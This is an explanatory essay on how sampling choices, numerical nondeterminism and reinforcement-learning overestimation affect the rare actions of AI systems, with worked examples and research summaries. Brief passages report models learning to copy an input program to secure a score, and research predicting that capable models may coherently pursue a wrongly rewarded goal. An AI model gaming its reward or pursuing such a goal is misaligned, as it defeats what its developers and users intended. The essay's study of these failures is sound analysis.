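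In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased the average harmfulness score of models based on Llama but had no clear effect on models based on Mistral.

### Cutting off the tail

No temperature above zero removes a bad option completely, so engineers often cut off the tail of the distribution before sampling. Three cutoffs are common:

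- Top-k keeps the k most likely options.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely options whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every option whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the highest one.

The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Hewitt and colleagues explained why a cutoff helps. They treat a language model's distribution as a mixture, λP + (1 − λ)Q, where P is the true distribution of the next word, Q is close to uniform, and λ is near 1. Q "smooths" P by putting a little probability on every word, including impossible ones. A cutoff is meant to undo the smoothing, or "desmooth", by recovering the set of words that are possible under P. If λ is 0.99 and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, an impossible word gets a probability of about 0.01/50,000, or 0.0000002, so any word with a probability well above that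 must be possible.

This idealized model also shows how a cutoff can remove too much. GPT-2, an early language model, gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so top-p with p = 0.95 removes every other continuation. Hewitt and colleagues therefore count two kinds of error: the true probability of the words that a cutoff removes, and the probability that it leaves on impossible words. Their method removes a word only if its probability is below a fixed threshold and below a second threshold that falls as the distribution spreads out.

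For the delivery vehicle, the two errors correspond roughly to omission and commission. On the empty pavement, top-p with p = 0.999 keeps only "continue" and prevents every stray swerve. But if a car door opens, a policy that has learned swerving poorly might give the needed swerve a probability of 0.7% and "continue" 99.3%. Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 then removes everything below about 5%, so the vehicle cannot swerve. The cutoff removes needed actions that the policy has underrated along with leftover probability. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) argues similarly that cutoffs in text generation systematically exclude words that people would choose.

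Cutoffs also interact with temperature. In the example with 50,000 bad tokens, a temperature of 1.3 lowers the sensible token's probability to 74%. Top-p with p = 0.95 then adds bad tokens until the total reaches 95%, which leaves a 22% chance of drawing one. Applying the same cutoff before the temperature keeps only the sensible token, and min-p removes the bad ones in either order. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) notes that top-p and min-p can let in more noise as the temperature rises, and proposes a cutoff that temperature does not affect, based on the shape of the sorted scores.

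The choice of cutoff may matter little at ordinary temperatures. La Rosa compared four cutoffs with plain sampling on six models that kept their accuracy. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, the largest gain was 3.3 points, though he used too few questions to rule out a gain of up to 9. At 1.3, every cutoff helped the models that had collapsed, and the best one for each model and task restored accuracy to within six points of its level at 0.7. That figure is slightly optimistic because he picked the best cutoff after seeing the results. All these tests had one checkable answer per question, so they don't show how often a cutoff removes something rare and necessary.

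### When a bad option outranks a good one

A probability cutoff works only if the good options rank above the bad ones. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that a threshold of 1 − c removes every impossible token if the model's probability for each token is at least c times its true probability. The possible tokens then hold at least c of the model's total probability, which leaves at most 1 − c for the impossible ones.

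This guarantee can require a high threshold. If the model never understates a true probability by more than 1%, a threshold of 0.01 is enough. If it sometimes understates one by half, the threshold has to be 0.5, which would remove every rare action and many common ones.

The ranking can also be wrong. One cause is the softmax bottleneck, a limit researchers described in 2018 and Finlayson and colleagues applied to cutoffs. A language model summarizes the text so far in a list of d numbers, often a few thousand, and calculates every token's score as a weighted sum of them. There are tens of thousands of tokens, so the model cannot set all their scores independently.

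Suppose a tiny version of the delivery vehicle's network summarizes each situation in a single number, h, and scores its four actions by multiplying h by 0 for "continue", 1 for "stop", 2 for "swerve left" and 3 for "swerve right". At h = 1, their probabilities are 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%. Now suppose a car door opens on a street where swerving right is best, stopping is acceptable and swerving left leads into traffic. Whenever this network ranks "swerve right" first, it also ranks "swerve left" above "stop", so any probability threshold that removes the left swerve also removes the stop.

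A real vehicle with four actions and hundreds of internal numbers would not have this limit, though its ranking could still be wrong for other reasons, such as having only 20 examples of a swerve. For language models, Finlayson and colleagues used the model's weights to identify tokens that might have probability because of the bottleneck. Their method can reject a likely token while keeping a less likely one. In pilot studies, it did better than threshold methods at open-ended writing, but only at settings close to greedy decoding.

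### Two faults at Anthropic

The probabilities can also go wrong after training, in the software that runs the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that degraded the answers of Claude, the company's language model, in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers, and the other two affected the choice of tokens.

On August 25, Anthropic engineers deployed a faulty configuration to servers that used Google's TPU chips. A change meant to speed up the software then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Some people who asked a question in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected three models for four to nine days, until the company reversed the change on September 2.

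The history of the other fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as most likely. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code to fix the cause, and removed the workaround. This exposed a second error, in the compiler that translates the code for the chips. The error affected a fast, approximate method of finding the top k tokens, which was supposed to be inexact only about the least likely ones. For certain batch sizes, the method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

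A cutoff offers little protection against either fault. Anthropic typically uses top-p with p set to 0.99 or 0.999, but this keeps anything with a high probability, including a Thai greeting whose probability a fault has raised. The second fault was in the selection step itself. Anthropic's usual tests did not catch the problems, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company has since switched to an exact top-k method and added tests for unexpected characters.

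### Always taking the most likely action

Greedy decoding prevents stray swerves on an empty pavement, but it also suppresses a needed action whenever the policy ranks that action second, as with the half-hidden child. Training can produce that ranking even when the demonstrations are good.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple case in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* There are n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct action. The demonstrator takes the correct action with probability 1 − p and an easy, familiar one with probability p. If the learner cannot tell the situations apart, the loss is lowest when it gives the easy action probability p and each of the n other actions probability (1 − p)/n.

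Suppose the delivery vehicle's operators faced three kinds of emergency equally often, one requiring a stop, one a left swerve and one a right swerve. They responded correctly 70% of the time and continued the other 30% because they reacted too late. A policy that recognizes an emergency but not which kind gives "continue" a probability of 30% and each alternative 23.3%. A greedy vehicle always takes the most probable action, so it continues in every emergency, although the operators did so in only 30% of them. A vehicle that samples from the policy chooses an alternative 70% of the time, but chooses the correct one only 23.3% of the time.

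Language models that reason at length before answering show a similar pattern. Pipis and colleagues gave such models problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if it repeated the same run of 30 tokens at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the larger model whose outputs it had learned from. In one case, the small model kept restating a fact it had already established, while the larger model made progress from the same point. Raising the temperature largely stopped the looping, but the small model's responses remained much longer than the larger one's. The researchers call raising the temperature a stopgap because it doesn't correct the errors in the learned probabilities.

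Users of some commercial models cannot choose greedy decoding. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature, top-p and top-k settings. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer posted an error message stating that the model accepts only the default temperature of 1.

### Rounding and server load

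The variation that remains under greedy decoding starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, 10²⁰ + 0.1 − 10²⁰, computed from left to right, gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 0.1 gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation in hosted language models' output to server load. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the chips split up long sums. The AI company asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After engineers made the order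 of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of this fix took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

These differences can change how well a model appears to perform. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of contest problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. With 32-bit numbers, the accuracy did not vary. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one run, but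 on another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

Rounding usually matters only when two options are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's choices at 32,640 steps using batch sizes of 1 and 32. The top choice changed at 62 steps, or 0.19%. At all 62, the two best scores were less than 0.05 apart, which for two options means a split no wider than about 51% to 49%. On the empty pavement, the scores for "continue" and "stop" are 7.4 apart, so rounding of this size could not make a greedy vehicle stop there. But when a child half hidden by a parked van comes into view, the two scores are almost tied just as "stop" overtakes "continue", and rounding may slightly change when the vehicle brakes. Always running the network on the same hardware with the same batch size avoids most of this variation.

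Larger discrepancies do occur in reinforcement learning, where developers often generate a language model's outputs with one program and calculate the training updates with another. The two programs can give different probabilities from the same weights. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that if rounding changes each score by at most a small amount ε, the logarithm of an option's probability p changes by at most about 2ε(1 − p). The change is therefore negligible for an option near 100% but not for a rare one. With ε = 0.1, a probability of 0.0002 could rise to about 0.00024. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports much larger differences, with occasional tokens that had a probability above 0.4 in the program that generated the text but only about 0.01 in the training program. By the same formula, that would take score errors of nearly 2. The paper attributes these cases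 to mismatches in hardware or numerical precision.

Greedy decoding makes behaviour more consistent but not fully repeatable. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models, repeating each request five times at each temperature. At a temperature of 1, the models switched between refusing, partly complying and complying on 13% to 24% of the requests. At a temperature of 0, which corresponds to greedy decoding, they still switched on 5% to 12%, although some of those switches came from the language model that classified the responses.

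Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to reduce near-ties by adding a training penalty whenever a model's two best scores were too close together. On a set of arithmetic word problems, the share of texts that changed with batch size fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The penalty widens the lead of whichever token the model already scores highest, whether or not that token is correct.

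## Why does a system trained to maximise reward choose actions it has hardly seen?

Imitation learning tends to neglect rare actions, but reinforcement learning can make the opposite mistake and favour them. Many reinforcement-learning programs estimate the total reward that will follow each action, then take the action with the highest estimate. A rare action's estimate is noisy because it is based on few examples, so it may be far too high, and choosing the highest estimate favours actions with overestimated rewards.

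### The luckiest error

Suppose a hospital program scores treatments by how well patients do afterwards. The usual treatment has a true average score of 1.0, and the program has enough records to estimate it almost exactly. Ten rare treatments each have a true average of 0.8, and the program has four records of each. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, so the estimate for each rare treatment has a standard error of 1/√4, or 0.5.

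Each of these estimates is right on average. But the highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of the ten rare-treatment estimates averages 0.8 + 1.54 × 0.5, or 1.57. Each rare treatment has a 34% chance of being estimated above 1.0, and the chance that all ten estimates fall below 1.0 is 0.655¹⁰, or 1.5%. The program therefore recommends an inferior rare treatment about 98.5% of the time.

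This is called maximization bias. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) rederives a general proof that the highest of several sample averages tends to overestimate the highest true value. More data reduces the problem. With 100 records of each rare treatment, the program would choose wrongly 21% of the time, and with 400, about 0.03%.

A common correction, which *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) traces to van Hasselt's work in 2010, splits the data into two independent halves, using one to select the best-looking action and the other to estimate its value. In the example, the selected treatment's estimate then averages about 0.8, slightly below the best available value instead of far above it, because the luck that got the treatment selected does not carry over to the other half. But the choice of treatment is no better, because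 the selecting half has only two records of each rare treatment, and a rare treatment is chosen about 99% of the time.

### How an error reaches earlier decisions

Q-learning, a standard way to learn values, works from records of single steps. Each record holds a situation s, an action a, the reward r, and the next situation s′. Training moves the estimate Q(s,a) towards a target:

r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

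The maximum covers every action a′ available in the next situation, including those nobody took there. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

Suppose patients face the choice among the eleven treatments only after an operation, and the alternative to operating is a drug truly worth 1.2. The operation brings no reward of its own, and γ is 0.99. The error then spreads as follows:

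1. After the operation, the highest estimate averages 1.57, although the best treatment is worth 1.0.
2. The target for operating becomes 0 + 0.99 × 1.57, or 1.55, when it should be 0.99.
3. The program now prefers the operation to the drug, by 1.55 to 1.2.
4. Any decision that leads to this one gets a target of 0.99 × 1.55, or 1.54, and so on backwards.

A patient who follows the program's advice has the operation and then a rare treatment, together worth 0.79, instead of a drug worth 1.2. Thousands of records of the operation would not correct the error, because they would all share the same inflated target. The error also shrinks slowly as it passes back to earlier decisions, with about 0.52 of the original 0.57 remaining ten decisions earlier.

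### Values for actions nobody tried

The estimated value of an action is noisy when the data contain only four records of it, and can be arbitrary when they contain none. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, use the term extrapolation error for unrealistic values given to combinations of situation and action that the data lack. They name three causes. The data may contain nothing similar to the action, or too few examples to show what usually follows it. Training also weights each example by how common it is in the data, even if the new policy would take quite different actions.

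The simplest programs store values in a table, with one entry for each action in each situation. Q-learning updates only the entries that occur in the data, so an untried action keeps its starting value. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the program learns the best policy for a fictitious world, in which every untried action ends the episode and gives its starting value as the reward. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, taking the maximum may select such an action just because its random starting value was high. Starting every entry at zero doesn't solve this, because an untried action still looks best if all the recorded actions led to penalties.

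A neural network estimates the value of an untried action from what it learned about other actions. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) shows that common networks tend to continue a trend in a straight line beyond the data. If the delivery vehicle's data includes swerves of up to 20 degrees, and the sharper ones did better, the network may give the highest value to the sharpest turn the wheels allow. On four simulated control datasets, the recorded actions averaged 62% to 84% of the largest possible size, while the actions with the highest estimated values averaged 95% to 99%.

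These values can also keep rising during training. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues explain in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) that when training raises the value of a recorded action, a smooth network also raises the values of similar untried actions. If one of those supplies the maximum used in the target, the target rises too, and the estimates can grow without limit.

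Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated this failure on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two programs used the same algorithm and learned from the same million steps, but only one controlled the robot during those steps. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, a program learned only from an expert policy's data. It soon switched to actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

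### Treating critically ill patients

Medical researchers usually work from fixed records because they cannot let an untested program experiment on patients. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes treatment policies learned from the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so aggressive treatment had a low estimated value. Almost none had gone untreated, so the records could not show that doing nothing was worse.

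Other learned policies treat more aggressively than clinicians do. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise*, found that a standard value-learning program gave sepsis patients higher doses of vasopressors than clinicians had. They changed the program to learn from the value of the clinicians' own choices when a patient's organ-failure score was below 5. They argue that clinicians are more reliable in mild cases, but have too little settled expertise in severe ones to guide the program. The new policy's doses fell between those of the standard program and those of clinicians. They estimate that 97.8% of patients would survive under the new policy, compared with 83.3% under clinicians.

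No patient was treated under this policy, so the 97.8% depends on how it was estimated. Wu and colleagues combined a learned model of outcomes with a reweighting of past patients. Gottesman and colleagues tested a similar method and found that its estimates were too high because the model's were. In their data, 21% of patients died, which corresponds to a value of about 30 on their scale. Their model-based estimates went as high as 70, even though a value of 50 would mean that no patients died.

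Higher doses alone do not prove that the program overestimated a rare action. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) found that their policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, while clinicians had given these drugs only about 40% of the time. They had limited the program to nine actions so that the data would cover each one better. The pattern remained when they tried another algorithm and when they combined several networks by vote. That makes a fluke in one network unlikely, but all the networks learned from records with the same gap. The data also did not include decisions by families and doctors to stop intensive treatment. Nanayakkara and colleagues therefore say that the difference does not imply that the physicians were wrong. They suggest, as a direction for research, that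 earlier or more frequent use of vasopressors might help some high-risk patients.

Supporters of such policies also point to patients whose doctors agreed with the program. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes a sepsis study by Raghu and colleagues in which estimated mortality was lowest when the clinicians' doses matched the recommended ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Sicker patients get more treatment and die more often, so a program that always recommended a low dose would also match the doctors best on the patients most likely to survive.

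Clinicians can compare the benefit estimated for a model with evidence from trials. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, does this for OVISS, a model that advises when to start the vasopressor vasopressin. Randomized trials give only low-certainty evidence that such drugs reduce deaths (relative risk 0.95, confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). The guide advises caution because the benefit estimated for OVISS was larger than these trials suggest. But it adds that other studies support the idea that timing matters, so a model that improves the timing might do better than the drug did in the trials.

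### An effective sample of 3.33 patients

Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, trained a program to choose doses of a sedative for intensive-care patients. It received a reward of 1 if the patient left without delirium and a penalty of 1 if delirium occurred. The program generally recommended lower doses than clinicians had given. Lee and colleagues checked it in two ways on 2,531 admissions:

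| Check | Program | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based: a second network estimates the value of each policy | 0.390 | −0.051 |
| Importance sampling: recorded outcomes, reweighted to resemble the policy | −0.475 | 0.283 |

The first check favours the program and the second favours the clinicians. But the second provides almost no evidence about the program, because its confidence interval runs from −3.197 to 1.222. Few patients had received anything like the recommended sequence of doses, so the estimate had an effective sample size of 3.33 admissions, or 0.13% of the data.

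The table also casts doubt on the first check, the model-based one. For the clinicians' own policy, importance sampling needs no reweighting and just averages the recorded outcomes, so its estimate of 0.283 should be close to the truth. The model-based estimate for the clinicians was 0.33 too low, an error about three-quarters as large as the program's apparent advantage of 0.44. Across five subsets of the data, the model-based estimate for the clinicians ranged from −0.570 to 0.436, while the average of the recorded outcomes stayed between 0.270 and 0.292.

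Lee and colleagues have a reasonable case for their approach. They trained the program with a method designed to avoid overestimating rare actions, then tested it on data from a hospital in another country. Both checks favoured it there, though the effective sample was only 8 of 274 admissions. They argue that trying such a program on patients without thorough offline testing would be unethical. They also say that their effective samples are too small for reasonable certainty, and call for larger ones before any prospective study.

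A more limited policy is easier to check. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* describes a program that gives advice only where clinicians treated similar patients in different ways. Its effective sample sizes were between 705 and 785, more than half of the test data. This restriction also means the program can never recommend a treatment that clinicians hardly used.

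### Penalizing poorly supported actions

The usual remedy for overestimation is to subtract a penalty, Γ(s,a), that is larger where there are fewer data:

Q̃(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − Γ(s,a)

The program then takes the action with the highest penalized value. In the hospital example, a penalty of two standard errors lowers the estimate for each rare treatment by 1.0 and the estimate for the well-measured usual treatment by almost nothing. The chance that the program still chooses a rare treatment falls from 98.5% to about 8%.

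The same penalty can make the system miss a better treatment. Suppose one of the ten rare treatments has a true value of 1.5. Its estimate has to exceed 2.0 to beat the usual treatment after the penalty, which happens only 16% of the time. The chance would be 50% with 16 records and 98% with 64, but a fixed dataset gains no new records. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a general property of such methods, which avoid actions with little data even if the true value might be high.

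Conservative Q-learning, the method Lee and colleagues used, applies a penalty without calculating standard errors. For each recorded action a, it adds this term to the training loss:

log Σ exp Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a)

The sum runs over all actions a′. The penalty equals −log π(a|s), the imitation-learning loss, for a policy π that applies softmax to the values. It therefore pulls the values towards reflecting how often people took each action, which puts rare actions at a disadvantage whether or not they worked well. Researchers still use the method in medicine, as in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026).

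Gulcehre and colleagues describe a similar problem with their own penalty, which ranks recorded actions above all others. It favours frequent actions over infrequent ones, which is harmful if the people or programs that produced the data often chose badly. They reduce the problem by giving more weight to records from successful episodes. Fujimoto and colleagues instead allow only actions that resemble the recorded ones, and choose the one with the highest value. They prove that, in a simplified, deterministic setting, this does at least as well as the policy that produced the data, starting from any recorded situation.

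### Recent work on the trade-off

Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, measured how performance changes as a policy moves further from its data. On nine simulated movement tasks, they used TD3+BC, a common method that trains a policy to choose actions with high estimated value while staying close to the recorded actions. The average score was 66.6 when the constraint to stay close was tight, 41.9 when it was looser and 19.3 when it was loosest. An extremely tight constraint also lowered the score by a few points.

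The researchers replaced the single policy with a chain of four, each required to stay close to the one before. At the same three levels, the average scores rose to 69.1, 79.9 and 41.4. Only the first policy supplied actions for the Q-learning targets, and it stayed closer to the data than the single policy had. The last policy, which controlled the robot, could move further from the data. This suggests that a system can use less familiar actions without their estimated values distorting its training, although the researchers did not establish that the value estimates were more accurate.

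The pattern of a penalty may matter as well as its size. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) proves that a mild penalty that breaks a symmetry of the problem can generalize arbitrarily worse than a severe one. For example, the delivery vehicle's data might include many left swerves around bins but few right swerves. A penalty based on those counts would discourage swerving right more than swerving left, even when the two scenes are exact mirror images. Adding mirrored copies of the data would remove the difference.

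Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that caution does more harm when a system will keep learning after deployment. If training on fixed data reduces an action's probability to almost zero, the system may never try it again and so never discover that it was good. They recommend keeping some probability on uncertain actions and giving the system a memory of recent results so that it can quickly abandon actions that fail. This is a position paper and reports no experiments of its own. The advice is less suitable for systems such as vehicles, where a single bad swerve may cause a crash.

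### Learning by live trial

A system that can try its actions will correct many overestimates. In the hospital example, the best-looking rare treatment starts with an average estimate of 1.57 from four records. New results average 0.8, so the estimate falls below 1.0 after about 12 more patients. The program then tries the next overrated treatment. Some live-learning methods add a bonus to uncertain actions so that the system tries them.

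Underestimates are harder to correct. If a rare treatment is truly worth 1.5, its first four results have a 16% chance of averaging less than 1.0. A program that always chooses the treatment with the highest estimate may then never try the rare one again, so the estimate stays wrong. Random exploration helps, but it works slowly when both the action and the situation are rare. Suppose the delivery vehicle takes a random action once in 1,000 decisions and meets an emergency once in 1,000. It would then explore in an emergency about once in a million decisions, or every 28 hours of driving. Simulators can supply more emergencies, but the policy still has to try the right response by chance before it can learn from it.

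### Giving rare successes more weight

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for systems that can make many attempts at the same task. Let p(τ) be the probability that an attempt earns a reward above a threshold τ. Ordinary training maximizes the average reward, which equals the integral of p(τ) over all thresholds when rewards are between 0 and 1. The paper's method, TailRL, maximizes the integral of log p(τ) instead. The derivative of log p is 1/p, so a threshold that the policy passes once in 1,000 attempts gets 1,000 times the weight it has in ordinary training.

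Suppose a policy makes 16 attempts at a task. Eight fail and score 0, seven are mediocre and score 0.5, and one is excellent and scores 1. Ordinary training commonly reinforces each attempt by its reward minus the group's average, which here is 0.28. Each mediocre attempt gets 0.22 and the excellent one gets 0.72, so the seven mediocre attempts together get about twice as much reinforcement as the excellent one.

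TailRL divides the credit for each threshold equally among the attempts that pass it. Eight attempts share the credit for the lower half of the scale, which gives them 0.0625 each, and the excellent attempt also gets all 0.5 for the upper half. Subtracting the group's average of 0.0625 leaves each mediocre attempt with 0 and the excellent one with 0.5.

In a test of this, a small language model had to rewrite C++ programs to run faster. A wrong program scored 0, and a correct one scored its speed relative to the original, so copying the original scored 1. Before training, 74.4% of attempts were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. With two ordinary training methods, the model learned to copy the original. More than 98% of its programs were correct, but the average score was just below 1. With TailRL, the average score was 2.92. On average, the best of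 1,024 TailRL attempts ran 7.7 times as fast as the original, while the best attempts with the ordinary methods were no faster than the original. However, a single attempt was less likely to be correct with TailRL than with the ordinary methods.

TailRL's advantage was greatest when the starting policy rarely succeeded. In a maze task, the starting policies found a shortest path in between 0.01% and about 1% of attempts. Ordinary methods failed to learn reliably from the weakest policies, while TailRL succeeded. The difference narrowed with better starting policies. In a task that involved clicking the right place on a screen, TailRL and the better ordinary method did about equally well with one attempt, but TailRL needed only four or eight attempts, depending on model size, to match the other method's results with 1,024.

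Extra attempts help when a program can test the results and keep the best, as with code, but the delivery vehicle gets only one attempt at a swerve. TailRL also gives little extra weight to rare failures. If 99.9% of attempts avoid a collision, the weight on passing that threshold is 1/0.999, almost the same as in ordinary training. TailRL still averages over tasks in the usual way, so an emergency that makes up 0.1% of training situations remains 0.1% of that average unless engineers include it more often.

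## Are rare failures random, or do they follow a pattern?

A system that rarely fails may make an occasional mistake on any input, or it may fail every time on a few inputs. Suppose the delivery vehicle swerves on an empty pavement. Its engineers can replay the recorded scene 100 times. If the vehicle drives straight on in nearly every replay, the swerve was an unlikely action that the policy happened to sample. If it swerves in every replay, something in the scene, such as a reflection in a puddle, triggers it.

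The test only works if something varies between replays. A vehicle that always takes the most likely action will normally repeat its mistake on an identical recording, whatever the cause, so the engineers would have to vary details that should not matter, such as the noise in the camera image.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the scattered part. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this distinction in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study whether capable language models will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess", taking actions that serve no goal.

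Suppose a model answers a question with four options, A to D, and A is correct. Each answer can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error of one try is the squared distance between the model's answer and the correct one, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. Averaged over many tries, the error has two parts:

error = bias² + variance

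Bias² is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and their average.

If the model chooses A 40% of the time and each other option 20% of the time, its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Bias² is then 0.6² + 3 × 0.2², or 0.48. The error is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, so the variance is 1.2 − 0.48, or 0.72. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error, so here it is 0.72/1.2, or 60%.

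Models with the same accuracy can have very different error-incoherence. If A is always the correct option, three models might behave as follows on ten questions:

| Behaviour | Accuracy | Average bias² | Average variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A on four questions, always B on the other six | 40% | 1.20 | 0 | 0% |
| On every question, A 40% of the time and B 60% | 40% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
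| On every question, A 40% of the time and B, C and D 20% each | 40% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |

Textbooks usually describe bias and variance across many training runs of the same kind of model. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model fixed and vary its random draws and, for some tasks, the worked examples in its prompt. Their main measure replaces squared distance with cross-entropy, the loss used in imitation learning. They got similar results with squared distance and with a version that scores answers only as right or wrong.

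### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all released in 2025. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about risky AI behaviour. In most experiments, a model tried each question at least 30 times. For the software repairs, the researchers recorded which tests each attempt passed and compared this with the target of passing every test.

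They then sorted the questions by a model's average reasoning length. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning and, in the software tasks, with the number of actions. This could be because models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared different tries at the same question. Tries with longer-than-median reasoning were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their wrong answers were more scattered (higher error-incoherence), as in the last row of the table compared with the row above it.

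This does not show that long reasoning causes scattered errors, because a model may reason longer because it has already made a mistake. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model but Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that a larger budget helps models correct their mistakes, but they did not test this explanation.

On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence (the share of error due to variance) stayed the same or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. Bias and variance both shrank on those questions, but bias shrank faster, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

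The same thing happened when the researchers trained networks of several sizes on a simpler task, imitating a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. In larger networks, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out a long sequence of steps reliably.

Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. This prediction goes well beyond the evidence, because bias can only be measured against a defined target, such as a correct answer or a set of software tests, and many real tasks have none. When the researchers asked open-ended safety questions, they could measure how much the answers varied but not how biased the answers were.

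They also believe that the goals set in training matched the intended ones for the tasks they tested. They expect bias to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing, because better models will pursue that reward more effectively. Newer models may behave differently from those of 2025.

### Easy questions with many tries

More recently, in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of an original and three close variants. Every model tried each question six times.

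The score for each family of four questions measures how likely a model is to be right every time. If a model answers a question correctly on c of its six tries, the chance that four tries drawn at random from the six are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Five correct tries give 5/15, or 33%. The family score is the product of these chances for the four questions, which is the chance that all 16 drawn tries are correct. A model with one mistake in its 24 tries at a family is right 95.8% of the time but scores only 33%.

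| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four | Right all four times | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

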